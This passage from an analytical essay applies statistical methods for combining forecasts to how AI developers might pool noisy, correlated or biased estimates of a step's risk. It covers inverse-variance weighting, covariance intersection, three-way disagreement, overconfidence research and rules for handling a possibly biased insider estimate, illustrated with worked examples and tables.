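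| Correlation | Best weight on B | Variance with the best weights | Variance with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Variance of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.469 | 0.480 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | -0.33 | 0.400 | 0.656 | 1.025 |

If the developers wrongly assume independence and keep weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their pooled estimate is worse than A's alone once the correlation exceeds 0.31. They would also still believe that the pooled estimate's variance was 0.4. Correlation worsens the simple average more. At a correlation of 0.5, the simple average beats the better of two developers only if the other's variance is less than 1.7 times as large, compared with three times under independence.

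B loses weight because each developer's error has a shared part and a private part. If the shared part has a variance of 0.3 and affects both developers equally, no weighting can reduce it, because it appears in full in every average of the two estimates. The weights can only reduce the private parts, which have variances of 0.2 for A and 1.7 for B. B's private variance is more than eight times A's, so B's weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.1.

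A shared error of this kind can never make B's weight negative. The error's variance can't exceed A's total variance of 0.5, and if it reached 0.5, A would have no private noise and B's weight would be zero. A negative weight is correct only if the shared error affects B more than A. That could happen if both used a benchmark that was too favourable to this model, but A also ran many other tests while B relied mainly on the benchmark.

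At a correlation of 0.8, for example, B's error is on average 1.6 times A's and in the same direction. If B's estimate is higher than A's, the benchmark was probably too favourable, so the truth is likely to be somewhat below even A's estimate. Suppose A's estimate is 0.2 and B's is 1. Both are positive, but the best pool is 1.33 × 0.2 - 0.33 × 1 = -0.07, so the step should not go ahead.

Claeskens and colleagues show that both weights stay between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. For A and B, this limit is 0.71 / 1.41 = 0.5. For two equally precise developers, the limit is 1, so neither ever gets a negative weight.

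Using a negative weight is risky, though, because it requires a precise estimate of the correlation. If the developers used the weights for a correlation of 0.8 when it was really 0.3, their pool would have a variance of 0.84. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights then vary a great deal. They point out that the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero isn't optimal, but for A and B it just means using A's estimate alone, which has a variance of 0.5 whatever the correlation is.

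Forecasters often ignore correlations altogether when they estimate weights. Bates and Granger suggested this, and Smith and Wallis support it. *Forecast combinations* cites large studies in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to allow for them. Ignoring correlations works well for forecasters of similar accuracy, because a correlation that is the same for every pair hardly changes their weights. It is less safe for developers A and B, because a moderate correlation is enough to make the noisier developer's estimate useless.

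### How many independent opinions there really are

With equally reliable developers, correlation leaves the weights equal but reduces the value of having more of them. If N developers each have a noise variance of σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (N - 1)ρ) / N.

The average of n independent developers has a variance of σ² / n, so the N correlated ones are worth

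N / (1 + (N - 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, five developers are worth 1.67 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than two. At 0.8 the ceiling is 1.25.

Clemen and Winkler showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little. The number of developers who think a step is safe is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

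When the five equally reliable developers in the standard model act on their average, a harmful step with V = -1 goes ahead 1.3% of the time if their errors are independent and 9.8% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second rate is still better than the 15.9% for one arbitrary member, but the correlation removes most of the benefit of pooling.

Correlation also makes the unilateralist's curse less severe. Developers who make the same mistakes disagree less, so the most optimistic one is less of an outlier. If the same five developers each acted whenever their own estimate was positive, at least one would take the harmful step about 41% of the time, compared with 58% when their errors were independent. A group of developers with a common culture may therefore seem to have the curse under control because its members rarely disagree, but it has also lost much of its ability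 to catch shared mistakes.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Developers could hardly measure the correlation between their errors, since that would take many past cases in which they all gave an estimate and later learned the truth. Engineers who merge readings from several sensors face a similar problem, and one of their solutions is a cautious rule called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, the rule combines the two precisions as

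ω / σ_A² + (1 - ω) / σ_B²,

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. Instead of adding the precisions in full, as inverse-variance weighting does, it takes a weighted average of them. The estimates get weights in proportion to the same two terms. Provided that the individual variances are correct, the pool is then never less precise than the formula promises, whatever the correlation is.

The user chooses ω to maximize the combined precision, which is a weighted average of A's precision of 2 and B's of 0.5. This average is highest at ω = 1, so the rule uses A's estimate alone. It does so because the worst case for any pool with positive weights is a correlation of 1, where the pool's standard deviation is the weighted average of A's and B's. Any weight on B then makes the result noisier than A's own estimate. In that case, the usual weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a variance of 0.72, compared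 with 0.5 for A alone.

Covariance intersection is more useful when the developers estimate several risks at once and neither is more precise about all of them. If A estimates misuse more precisely and B estimates loss of control more precisely, the rule can give weight to both developers' estimates instead of discarding one set.

Guarding against a correlation of 1 is very pessimistic for a single estimate, because such a correlation would mean that A and B had no private errors. The developers may be able to rule out the worst cases. If they know which tests they share and can argue that the correlation is at most 0.3, they can use the best weights for 0.3, which are about 0.89 and 0.11. The variance is then 0.479 at worst and 0.422 if the errors are independent, both lower than the variance of A alone.

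Pooling requires less care when developers are equally reliable. The simple average of their estimates is then no noisier than any single estimate, however strongly their errors are correlated, so they can pool without knowing the correlation. They only have to avoid treating agreement among their estimates as if it came from independent sources.

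## Where a measure of each actor's reliability could come from

Inverse-variance weighting needs a noise variance for each developer, and developers do not publish one. Someone has to infer it from a developer's past accuracy, its stated confidence, its disagreements with others, or its reactions to their estimates. Researchers have tried all of these methods on economic forecasts, clocks or guessing games, where the true answer usually becomes known or similar questions at least recur, but neither is the case for a catastrophe that has never happened.

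### Track records

Suppose A and B had each estimated ten quantities like V whose true values later became known. A's mean squared error would be smaller than B's 98% of the time, and the ratio of the two errors would be within a factor of two of the correct ratio about 71% of the time. Ten results would usually be enough to set useful weights.

Forecasts of a catastrophe provide much less information about reliability, because the outcome is either yes or no and has so far always been no. If one developer puts the risk of each release at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, every harmless release favours the first developer by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99. It would take about 254 harmless releases in a row to favour the first developer by ten to one. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence for the second developer, but it would come too late for the weights to matter much.

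Researchers therefore judge forecasters on questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill carries over. They used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to look for evidence that it does. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

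The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, so unweighted pooling helped far more than relying on the most accurate group would have. Individual participants did not beat a formula based on the assumption that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

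Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100. The institute concludes that accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

Despite this result, short-run skill may still carry over to long-run forecasts. A noisy but unbiased forecaster is as likely to overestimate a risk as to underestimate it, so short-run accuracy and the size of the long-run estimate should be uncorrelated even if the best short-run forecasters were also the best long-run ones. Checking whether they are would require knowing the true long-run risks. The result does suggest that weighting this group by short-run accuracy would hardly change its pooled estimate.

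The comparison changes when only AI questions are counted. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that actually occurred on four measures, and experts had given it 24.6%. One of the four was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so together they may count for little more than one result, which would favour the experts by about three to one. Both groups also erred in the same direction, so the results are better evidence of bias than of noise.

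A longer record is accumulating from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer precise questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Forecasts this far apart make it easier to tell who is more accurate, but one result can't show whether an expert who gave a high chance understands AI better or just expects more of it.

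Even a good record may go out of date. If a developer changes its staff and tests with each generation of models, that record is only a partial guide to how reliable its current estimates are.

### Stated confidence

A developer could state how uncertain it is about its own estimate. This requires no data on outcomes, but people tend to be surer of their estimates than their accuracy justifies, a bias psychologists call overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges in which people are 90% confident contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. At 50%, if errors follow a bell curve, the real noise variance is about six times what people believe.

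Training and regular feedback do not cure overconfidence. Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were on average 53% confident but right 23% of the time. When they were certain, they were right only two thirds of the time. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time, which corresponds to a noise variance about 7.5 times as large as they thought. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms, and judging one's own firm is closer to a developer judging its own model.

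Overconfidence does not always distort the actors' relative weights. If A and B both understate their noise variances by a factor of four, stating 0.125 and 0.5, A's weight is still 0.8 because the common factor cancels. But they will think the pooled estimate has a variance of 0.1 when it is really 0.4. The prior then gets too little weight, and developers who pool log-odds may calculate an expected risk below the limit when the correct figure is above it.

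Unequal overconfidence is more damaging. If only B understates its variance by a factor of four, it appears as reliable as A, and the pool becomes worse than A alone. If B understates it by a factor of six, A's weight falls to 0.4 and the variance of the pool doubles to 0.8. The less reliable actor usually seems to be the one that understates its variance. In *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance*, Deaves, Lei and Schröder found that the weaker members of a panel of German stock market forecasters tended to be the overconfident ones.

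Two posts on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compare stated uncertainty with actual errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) shows that forecasters differ enormously in the uncertainty they state. For forecasts one to two years ahead, their squared errors were on average two to four times as large as their stated variances implied, though the margins of error were wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they were if anything too cautious. The companion post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), shows that errors rose almost one for one with stated uncertainty for forecasts up to three quarters ahead. Beyond a year, there was no relationship for economic growth and only a weak one for inflation, where a 10% increase in the stated standard deviation went with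 errors 2% to 5% larger.

If the same weak relationship held for two developers who stated variances of 0.5 and 2, their real variances would differ by a factor of 1.3 to 2 instead of 4. The stated variances give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which are worse than a simple average whenever the real factor is below about 1.9. Since most forecasts of AI catastrophe are for much more than a year ahead, stated precision should probably influence the weights only slightly.

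Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts how much AI would help attackers. The experts varied greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty. Language models playing the part of experts stated less uncertainty than the humans, especially about more capable AI, and predicted a lower total risk. Weighting by stated precision would give the models the most influence where the estimates are hardest to make, and would lower the pooled risk.

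Occasionally, overconfidence can be detected before anyone knows the outcome. The average squared error of a group's members equals the variance of their estimates around the group's average plus the squared error of that average, so it can't be smaller than the variance, which measures their disagreement. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to the uncertainty that experts state about their own forecasts. Taken at face value, these shares mean that the experts' squared errors must exceed their stated variances by at least 4% on average, even if their average forecast is exactly right. This doesn't identify which experts are overconfident.

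Stated precision becomes even less trustworthy when actors can gain influence by exaggerating it. When A's estimate was -0.5 and B's was 1.5, the weighted pool was -0.1. B could have made it positive by claiming a noise variance just below 1.5 instead of its true 2, and nobody could have proved the claim false. A might then exaggerate too. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar confidence "arms race" among politicians, who gain credibility by appearing surer than their rivals. If A and B exaggerated by the same factor, their weights would still be correct, but they would overestimate the pool's precision. Forecasting competitions can discourage exaggeration with a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their variance honestly, but this works only if there is an outcome to score.

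### Pairs who share their confidence

Two people who can talk freely might judge each other's reliability better than a formula does. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested this by showing pairs of people two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch, and if their choices differed, the pair talked until they agreed.

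If two people could communicate both what they saw and how noisy their perception was, they could use inverse-variance weighting, and the precision of their combined estimate would be the sum of their individual precisions. Bahrami and colleagues proposed that people share only their confidence, which the model treats as the estimate divided by its standard deviation. Adding the two confidences weights each estimate by one over its standard deviation instead of one over its variance, which gives the noisier person too much influence. The pair then does better than its better member only if the other member's standard deviation is less than 2.4 times as large (5.8 times for variance).

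The results fitted this model well. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar abilities outperformed their better member. When the experimenters secretly added noise to one person's display, the advantage disappeared, and most pairs whose abilities differed by more than the limit did worse than their better member. In another version, pairs benefited from talking even though nobody told them whether they had been right. That is encouraging for problems without feedback, but people have a lifetime of practice in judging how clearly they saw something, and nobody has comparable practice in judging the risk of an AI catastrophe.

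A and B are just inside the limit, since their noise variances differ by a factor of four. Sharing confidence would give them a pool with a variance of 0.444, which is better than A alone. But when their estimates are -0.5 and 1.5, A's confidence is -0.71 and B's is 1.06. The sum is positive, which favours going ahead, even though the properly weighted pool is negative. B's view would also prevail if they followed whoever was more confident. *Does interaction matter?* reports an experiment in which this shortcut was as accurate as discussion for people of nearly equal reliability and less accurate for others.

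A statement such as "we are 84% sure this is safe" is therefore not enough to set a weight, because it could come from a precise test with a mildly reassuring result or a rough test with a very reassuring one. People also mean very different things by the same expression of confidence, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes. Developers should at least report their estimate and its noise variance separately.

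In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012), Bahrami and colleagues gave the noisy display to the same member of each pair throughout, so the difference in ability was obvious. Pairs who talked still did worse than their better member, while pairs who could not talk but marked their confidence on a scale did about as well as theirs. When abilities were similar, talking worked well and adding the scale made the results worse.

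Politeness may partly explain why people don't weight opinions by ability. In similar experiments in Denmark, Iran and China, participants gave a partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, however much the two differed in ability. They did so even when they received explicit feedback about the difference or could earn money for joint accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* calls this equality bias, and adds that members of small groups also match one another's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability.

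### Disagreement among three developers

With a third developer, it is possible to work out how noisy each one is without ever learning who was right. Suppose A, B and C assess the same series of steps. Subtracting B's estimate from A's removes V and leaves only the difference between their errors. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the average square of this difference, d_AB, equals σ_A² + σ_B². The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving all three gives

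σ_A² = (d_AB + d_AC - d_BC) / 2,

with matching formulas for B and C. If C's noise variance is 1, the average squared differences are 2.5 for A and B, 1.5 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. The formula gives A a noise variance of (2.5 + 1.5 - 3) / 2 = 0.5, as it should.

Grubbs developed this kind of estimate in 1948 for measuring instruments. *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018) traces the three-clock version, called the three-cornered hat, to Gray and Allan in 1974. Clocks are a good comparison because there is no better clock to check the best ones against. The method also extends to more than three sources. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013) applies a formula for this to catalogues of the positions of radio sources in the sky.

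The method needs a lot of questions. With 38 questions, the number that have resolved in the tournament, the estimate of A's noise variance would have a standard error of 0.32, when the variance itself is only 0.5. About one time in twenty, the estimate would be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. With ten questions, the method would rank B above A 12% of the time, compared with 2% if the true answers were known. Noise in a partner's estimates also increases the error, so if C's noise variance were 8, the standard error for A with 38 questions would rise to 0.75. Two developers without a third can still compare how much each one's estimates vary across steps with how much their estimates vary together, but *Another look at the Grubbs estimators* warns that this often takes very large samples.

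Asking more questions does not help if the assumptions are wrong. The table shows the noise variances the method would report after an unlimited number of questions.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, raw test results (correct values) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B share an error with a variance of 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.8 | -0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
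| All three report beliefs that already include the prior | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

When A and B share an error, they disagree less, so both look more precise than they are and C looks less precise than it is. In the second row, C is the only developer that could expose the shared error, but it would get 12% of the weight when it should get 32%. An error that all three share cancels out of every difference, so disagreement cannot reveal it. In the last row, each developer has moved its test result a different distance towards the prior, so the method fails because subtracting one belief from another no longer removes V.

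This approach suits AI risk mainly because it doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe. Three developers could estimate the danger of several dozen models or kinds of misuse and compare their results. They would have to test one another's models, including unreleased ones, and keep their estimates independent. They would also have to assume that whoever is most precise about ordinary risks is also most precise about extreme ones.

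### A lone extreme estimate

Developers facing a single step have no series of disagreements to learn from, but one very large disagreement is still evidence about reliability. When B's noise variance is known to be 2, the pooled estimate lies a fifth of the way from A's estimate to B's, however far apart they are. When B's noise variance is unknown, a large distance between the estimates is evidence that B is noisy.

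Leaving aside the prior for V, suppose A's noise variance is 0.5 as before, but B's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 8. The gap between the two estimates then has a variance of 1 if B is precise and 8.5 if it is not, so a gap of 3 would be very unusual in the first case but unremarkable in the second. Given the observed gap, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that B is precise. B's weight is the average of its weights in the two cases (0.5 if precise, 0.06 if not), weighted by the probability of each case.

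| Gap between B's estimate and A's | Probability that B is precise | Weight on B | How far B moves the pool | How far it would if B's variance were known to be 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

A more extreme estimate can have less effect than a moderate one. If A's estimate is -0.3 and B's is 1.7, the pooled estimate is 0.11 and the developers should take the step. If B's estimate is 2.7 instead, the pooled estimate falls to -0.05 and they should hold back. This helps against the unilateralist's curse, since the developer most eager to act often has the outlying estimate.

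The argument depends on knowing more about A's reliability than about B's. If both had unknown variances with the same two possible values, a large gap between their estimates would mean that at least one of them was probably noisy, but not which one, and the best pooled estimate would be the midpoint. With several developers, the one whose estimate is far from all the others is probably the noisy one, unless the others agree because they made the same mistake.

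A lone pessimist's estimate loses weight in the same way. This is more worrying, because the pessimist may have found a danger that everyone else overlooked. The others should ask what the estimate is based on before discounting it, because even a small probability that the pessimist is right can push the expected risk over the limit.

Often no single estimate is far from all the others. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. These figures differ by 5.3 in log-odds, far more than A's and B's noise would normally produce, but each group has several members, so neither is a lone outlier.

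### Who changes their mind

People's reactions to each other's estimates can also be evidence of their reliability. In *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy*, Zhang proposes a method that first looks for clusters in people's initial estimates of a single quantity. If there are two or more clusters, everyone sees advice, such as the group's average, and may revise their estimate. The method then measures how far each person moved as a fraction of the distance to the advice. The final estimate is the mean of the revised estimates in the cluster that moved least on average. The reasoning is that better-informed people have already taken account of most of the information in the advice.

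A and B show why this can work. A should move a fifth of the way towards B's estimate, which is 0.4 of the way to their average. B should move four fifths of the way towards A's estimate, which is 1.6 times the distance to the average. Zhang's formula for people who differ only in noise also gives 0.4 and 1.6. An observer who knew nothing about either developer's tests could halve each of these numbers and subtract the result from one to recover the correct weights, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

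This works only if B knows it is B. If both developers thought they were A, each would move 0.4 of the way and the observer would conclude they were equally reliable. The observer would reach the same conclusion if they treated each other as equals and both moved to the average. Zhang acknowledges that when people differ only in noise, the method may even choose the wrong group, because the better-informed may be less sure of themselves.

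The method is better at detecting bias. If well-informed people realise that many others share a misconception, they will see little reason to move towards an average that includes it, while those with the misconception will see no problem with the average. The well-informed do not have to know how large the bias is or how many people have it. But the method can fail if the well-informed conform too readily or don't realise that others are biased, or if those with the misconception are stubborn. The clusters also have to be distinct. Zhang suggests a gap of more than about two standard deviations, which for groups as noisy as A and B would mean biases that differ by at least 2.2. Noise alone would not normally produce clusters that far apart.

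*Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* reports that, within these limits, the method consistently beat the alternatives on several data sets, including one in which the advice came from an AI system. The participants had little reason to defend their first answers, but a developer with a product to release might refuse to revise its estimate for commercial reasons and so appear well informed. If developers knew that the group gave more weight to those who revised least, even those with the noisiest estimates would have an incentive not to revise them.

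## What weight a precise but biased estimate deserves

A model's developer usually knows it best but also stands to profit from releasing it, so the developer's estimate may be precise but too optimistic. Suppose A, the insider, overestimates V by b on average. (From here on, b is A's bias, not the benefit of a step.) B is an outsider with no stake in the decision, so its estimate is unbiased. The noise variances are still 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

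### Known, unknown and shared bias

If the group knows A's bias, it can subtract that bias from A's estimate. Suppose b is 1, A's estimate is 0.6 and B's is -0.5. A's corrected estimate is -0.4, and the pooled estimate with the usual weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is -0.42. Without the correction, the pooled estimate would have been 0.38, and the step would have gone ahead. The weights stay the same because subtracting a constant doesn't change the noise. But the correction works only while A's bias stays the same. If A learns that the group subtracts 1, it can report a figure that is 1 higher.

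More often the group suspects a bias but doesn't know its size or even its direction. If the possible biases are centred on zero and have a variance of β², A's mean squared error is σ_A² + β², and this takes the place of its noise variance in the weighting formula. A's weight becomes

σ_B² / (σ_A² + β² + σ_B²).

In the running example, A's weight is 2 / (2.5 + β²). It is 0.57 when β² is 1 and falls to 0.5, the same as B's, when β² is 1.5. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for a bias of fixed size, with b² in place of β².

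Uncertainty about A's bias also limits how much further testing can raise A's weight. With β² at 1.5, eliminating A's noise would raise its weight only from 0.5 to 0.57. If the group expects A to be too optimistic but is unsure by how much, it should subtract the expected bias and use the variance of the remaining bias as β².

A bias that A and B share is harder to deal with. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, so is every weighted average of them, because the weights add up to one. Comparing the developers with one another, as in the earlier method for estimating noise, doesn't reveal the bias either. The group can only give the pooled estimate less weight and the prior more. Suppose the prior has a mean of -0.2 and still has a variance of 1. Without a shared bias, the step is worth taking only if the pooled estimate exceeds 0.08. If A and B may share a bias with a variance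 of 1, that threshold rises to 0.28.

Adding more developers helps only if enough of them are unbiased. Wang, Wang and Miao (2021), in *A robust fusion-extraction procedure with summary statistics*, study how to combine sources when nobody knows which are biased. They mention five studies of power lines and childhood leukaemia, for which different pooling methods gave opposite answers because two of the studies had sampled only people living near the lines. Their method, which starts from a weighted median, can succeed with a minority of unbiased data if the biases point in different directions and partly cancel. If the biases all point the same way, more than half of the data must come from unbiased sources. Wang and colleagues consider this worst case rare because biases tend to be irregular, but developers that all profit from going ahead could well be an exception. With only two developers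 of equal weight, one biased and one not, nobody can tell from the estimates alone which one is biased.

### How much bias precision weighting can tolerate

Suppose the group ignores A's bias and uses the ordinary precision weights. Write S for σ_A² + σ_B². A's weight is σ_B² / S, so the pool has a bias of σ_B²·b / S and a noise variance of σ_A²σ_B² / S. Its mean squared error is

σ_A²σ_B² / S + σ_B⁴b² / S².

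B's mean squared error is σ_B². Dividing both by σ_B² shows that the pool is more accurate than B alone when

σ_A² / S + σ_B²b² / S² < 1.

Since 1 - σ_A² / S equals σ_B² / S, this simplifies to b² < S, or

|b| < √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

For A and B, the limit is a bias of √2.5, or 1.58. A's own estimate becomes less accurate than B's once its bias exceeds 1.22, but the ordinary pool, which gives A 80% of the weight, remains more accurate than B alone until the bias reaches 1.58.

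The group cannot reliably tell from a single step whether A's bias has passed the limit. The only evidence is the gap between the two estimates, which averages b and has a variance of S, so the limit is exactly one standard deviation of the gap. A conventional 5% test flags a bias only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which is 3.10 for A and B. If A's bias is 1.58, this happens about 17% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no bias. The bias would have to be about 4.4 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The group could also detect a bias of 1.58 about 80% of the time by comparing the estimates for eight different steps, provided that A had the same bias in all of them.

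Oberst and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulations of several methods. Most did worst when the squared bias was of the same order as the variance of the unbiased estimate, because such a bias is large enough to make the pooled estimate less accurate but small enough to be hard to detect.

### What the bias does to decisions

The earlier formula for the expected payoff extends easily to biased estimates. If an estimate has bias c and noise variance s, acting on its sign yields

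φ(c / √(1 + s)) / √(1 + s),

where φ is again the height of the standard bell curve. The table shows the results when A's bias is 1.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Expected payoff | Chance that a harmful step (V = -1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool after subtracting the known bias | 0.40 | 0.337 | 5.7% |
| Pool with A's weight lowered to 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.290 | 27.8% |
| Pool with ordinary precision weights | 1.04 | 0.268 | 37.6% |
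| A decides alone | 1.50 | 0.233 | 50.0% |
| B decides alone | 2.00 | 0.230 | 24.0% |
| Each acts on its own sign | – | 0.197 | 62.0% |

When A was unbiased, letting it decide alone was almost as good as pooling. With a bias of 1, A alone is hardly better than B alone. The ordinary pool still has a clearly higher payoff than either. It lets the harmful step through more often than B does, but makes up for this by letting a good step (V = 1) go ahead 99.8% of the time, compared with 76% under B.

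How much bias is tolerable therefore depends on what the group wants. The limit of 1.58 applies to mean squared error. In expected payoff, the ordinary pool does worse than B once A's bias exceeds 1.29. This limit is lower because the group acts when the estimate is above zero, which is the best cut-off only if the estimate is unbiased. If the group cares mainly about stopping a step with V = -1, the limit is 0.69. For a step whose possible harm far exceeds its possible benefit, the relevant limit is probably closer to 0.69 than to 1.58.

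### How bias adds to the unilateralist's curse

If A and B each act on the sign of their own estimate, the harmful step goes ahead 30% of the time without bias and 62% of the time when A's estimate has a bias of 1. If the developers cannot communicate and use the thresholds that were best for an unbiased A, the same bias raises the chance from 8% to 48%. B almost always holds back because it trusts A to judge better, which leaves the decision to A, whose estimate is biased.

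The highest estimate decides, and it tends to come from whoever has an upward bias. With no bias, the higher of A's and B's estimates exceeds V by 0.63 on average. This excess rises to 1.25 if A's bias is 1, but falls only to 0.25 if A's bias is -1, because B's estimate is then more often the higher one. An upward bias therefore raises the deciding estimate by more than a downward bias of the same size lowers it.

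Bias can make a harmful step more likely even when the industry is unbiased on average. Suppose the five equally reliable developers in the standard model each have a noise variance of 1 and a bias drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If each acts on the sign of its own estimate, at least one takes the harmful step 75% of the time, up from 58% without bias. If they act on the average of their estimates, the chance is 5.7%. Bias also tends to put the same developer in the lead every time, whereas with noise alone the leader varies.

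Remedies that leave beliefs unchanged protect only partly against bias. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that letting the tallest member decide does not correct that member's own biases. They expect a majority vote to reduce bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent. Among the five developers with independent biases, a majority wrongly approves the harmful step 9% of the time. If all five had the same upward bias of 1, a majority would do so half the time.

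### Rules that respond to the gap

The group might hope to use A's estimate when its bias is small and drop it when the bias is large. Statisticians have proposed several rules intended to do this, based on the gap between the two estimates. Each starts from B's estimate and moves some distance towards A's. Suppose B's estimate is -1 and A's is 2.2, so the gap is 3.2, or 2.02 standard deviations. Ordinary precision weighting moves 80% of the way and gives 1.56.

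A pretest checks whether the gap is statistically significant. If it isn't, the group uses the ordinary pool, and if it is, the group uses B's estimate alone. Here the gap exceeds the cut-off of 3.10, so the result is -1 and the step does not go ahead. But if A's estimate had been slightly less optimistic, at 2.0, the gap would have been 3.0, which is below the cut-off. The group would then have used the ordinary pool, and the step would have gone ahead with a result of 1.4.

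Soft-thresholding removes this jump. Like the test, it gives the ordinary pool up to the cut-off, but beyond that the group's estimate still moves by the largest amount the test would have allowed. That amount is 0.8 × 3.10 = 2.48, so the result stays at 1.48 even if A becomes more optimistic.

If the size of A's bias, b, is known, the best weight for A is 2 / (b² + 2.5). The plug-in rule of Oberst and colleagues replaces the unknown b² with the squared gap, which gives A a weight of 2 / (10.24 + 2.5) = 0.16 and a result of -0.50. The squared gap is larger than b² on average because it also contains the noise of both estimates, so the rule tends to give A too little weight. A can move the result at most 0.63 from B's estimate, which happens when the gap is exactly one standard deviation.

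The next table gives the mean squared error of each rule for A and B. Using B alone always gives an error of 2. Cut-offs are in standard deviations of the gap.

| Rule | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 5 | Very large b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision weights | 0.40 | 1.04 | 2.96 | 6.16 | 16.40 | no limit |
| Pretest, cut-off 1.96 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 3.09 | 4.22 | 3.28 | 2.00 |
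| Soft-thresholding, cut-off 1.96 | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.61 | 4.65 | 7.51 | 8.15 |
| Soft-thresholding, cut-off 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Plug-in rule | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.38 | 2.00 |

The pretest does badly at moderate biases, which it usually misses. The plug-in rule is the most cautious and gives up much of the gain from an unbiased A, but it stays more accurate than B until the bias reaches about 2.3, and its error is at most about 20% higher than B's. Oberst and colleagues prove that its error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate when the noise variances are known and the estimates are independent. In their simulations, it tolerated more bias than any of the alternatives at their standard settings.

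Soft-thresholding's error depends heavily on the cut-off. Lin and colleagues recommend the method and say it has a lower worst-case risk than the other two rules they compare, precision weighting and the pretest. But at their default cut-off of 1.96, its error for A and B reaches 8.15, while the pretest's peaks at about 4.3, though a lower cut-off avoids this.

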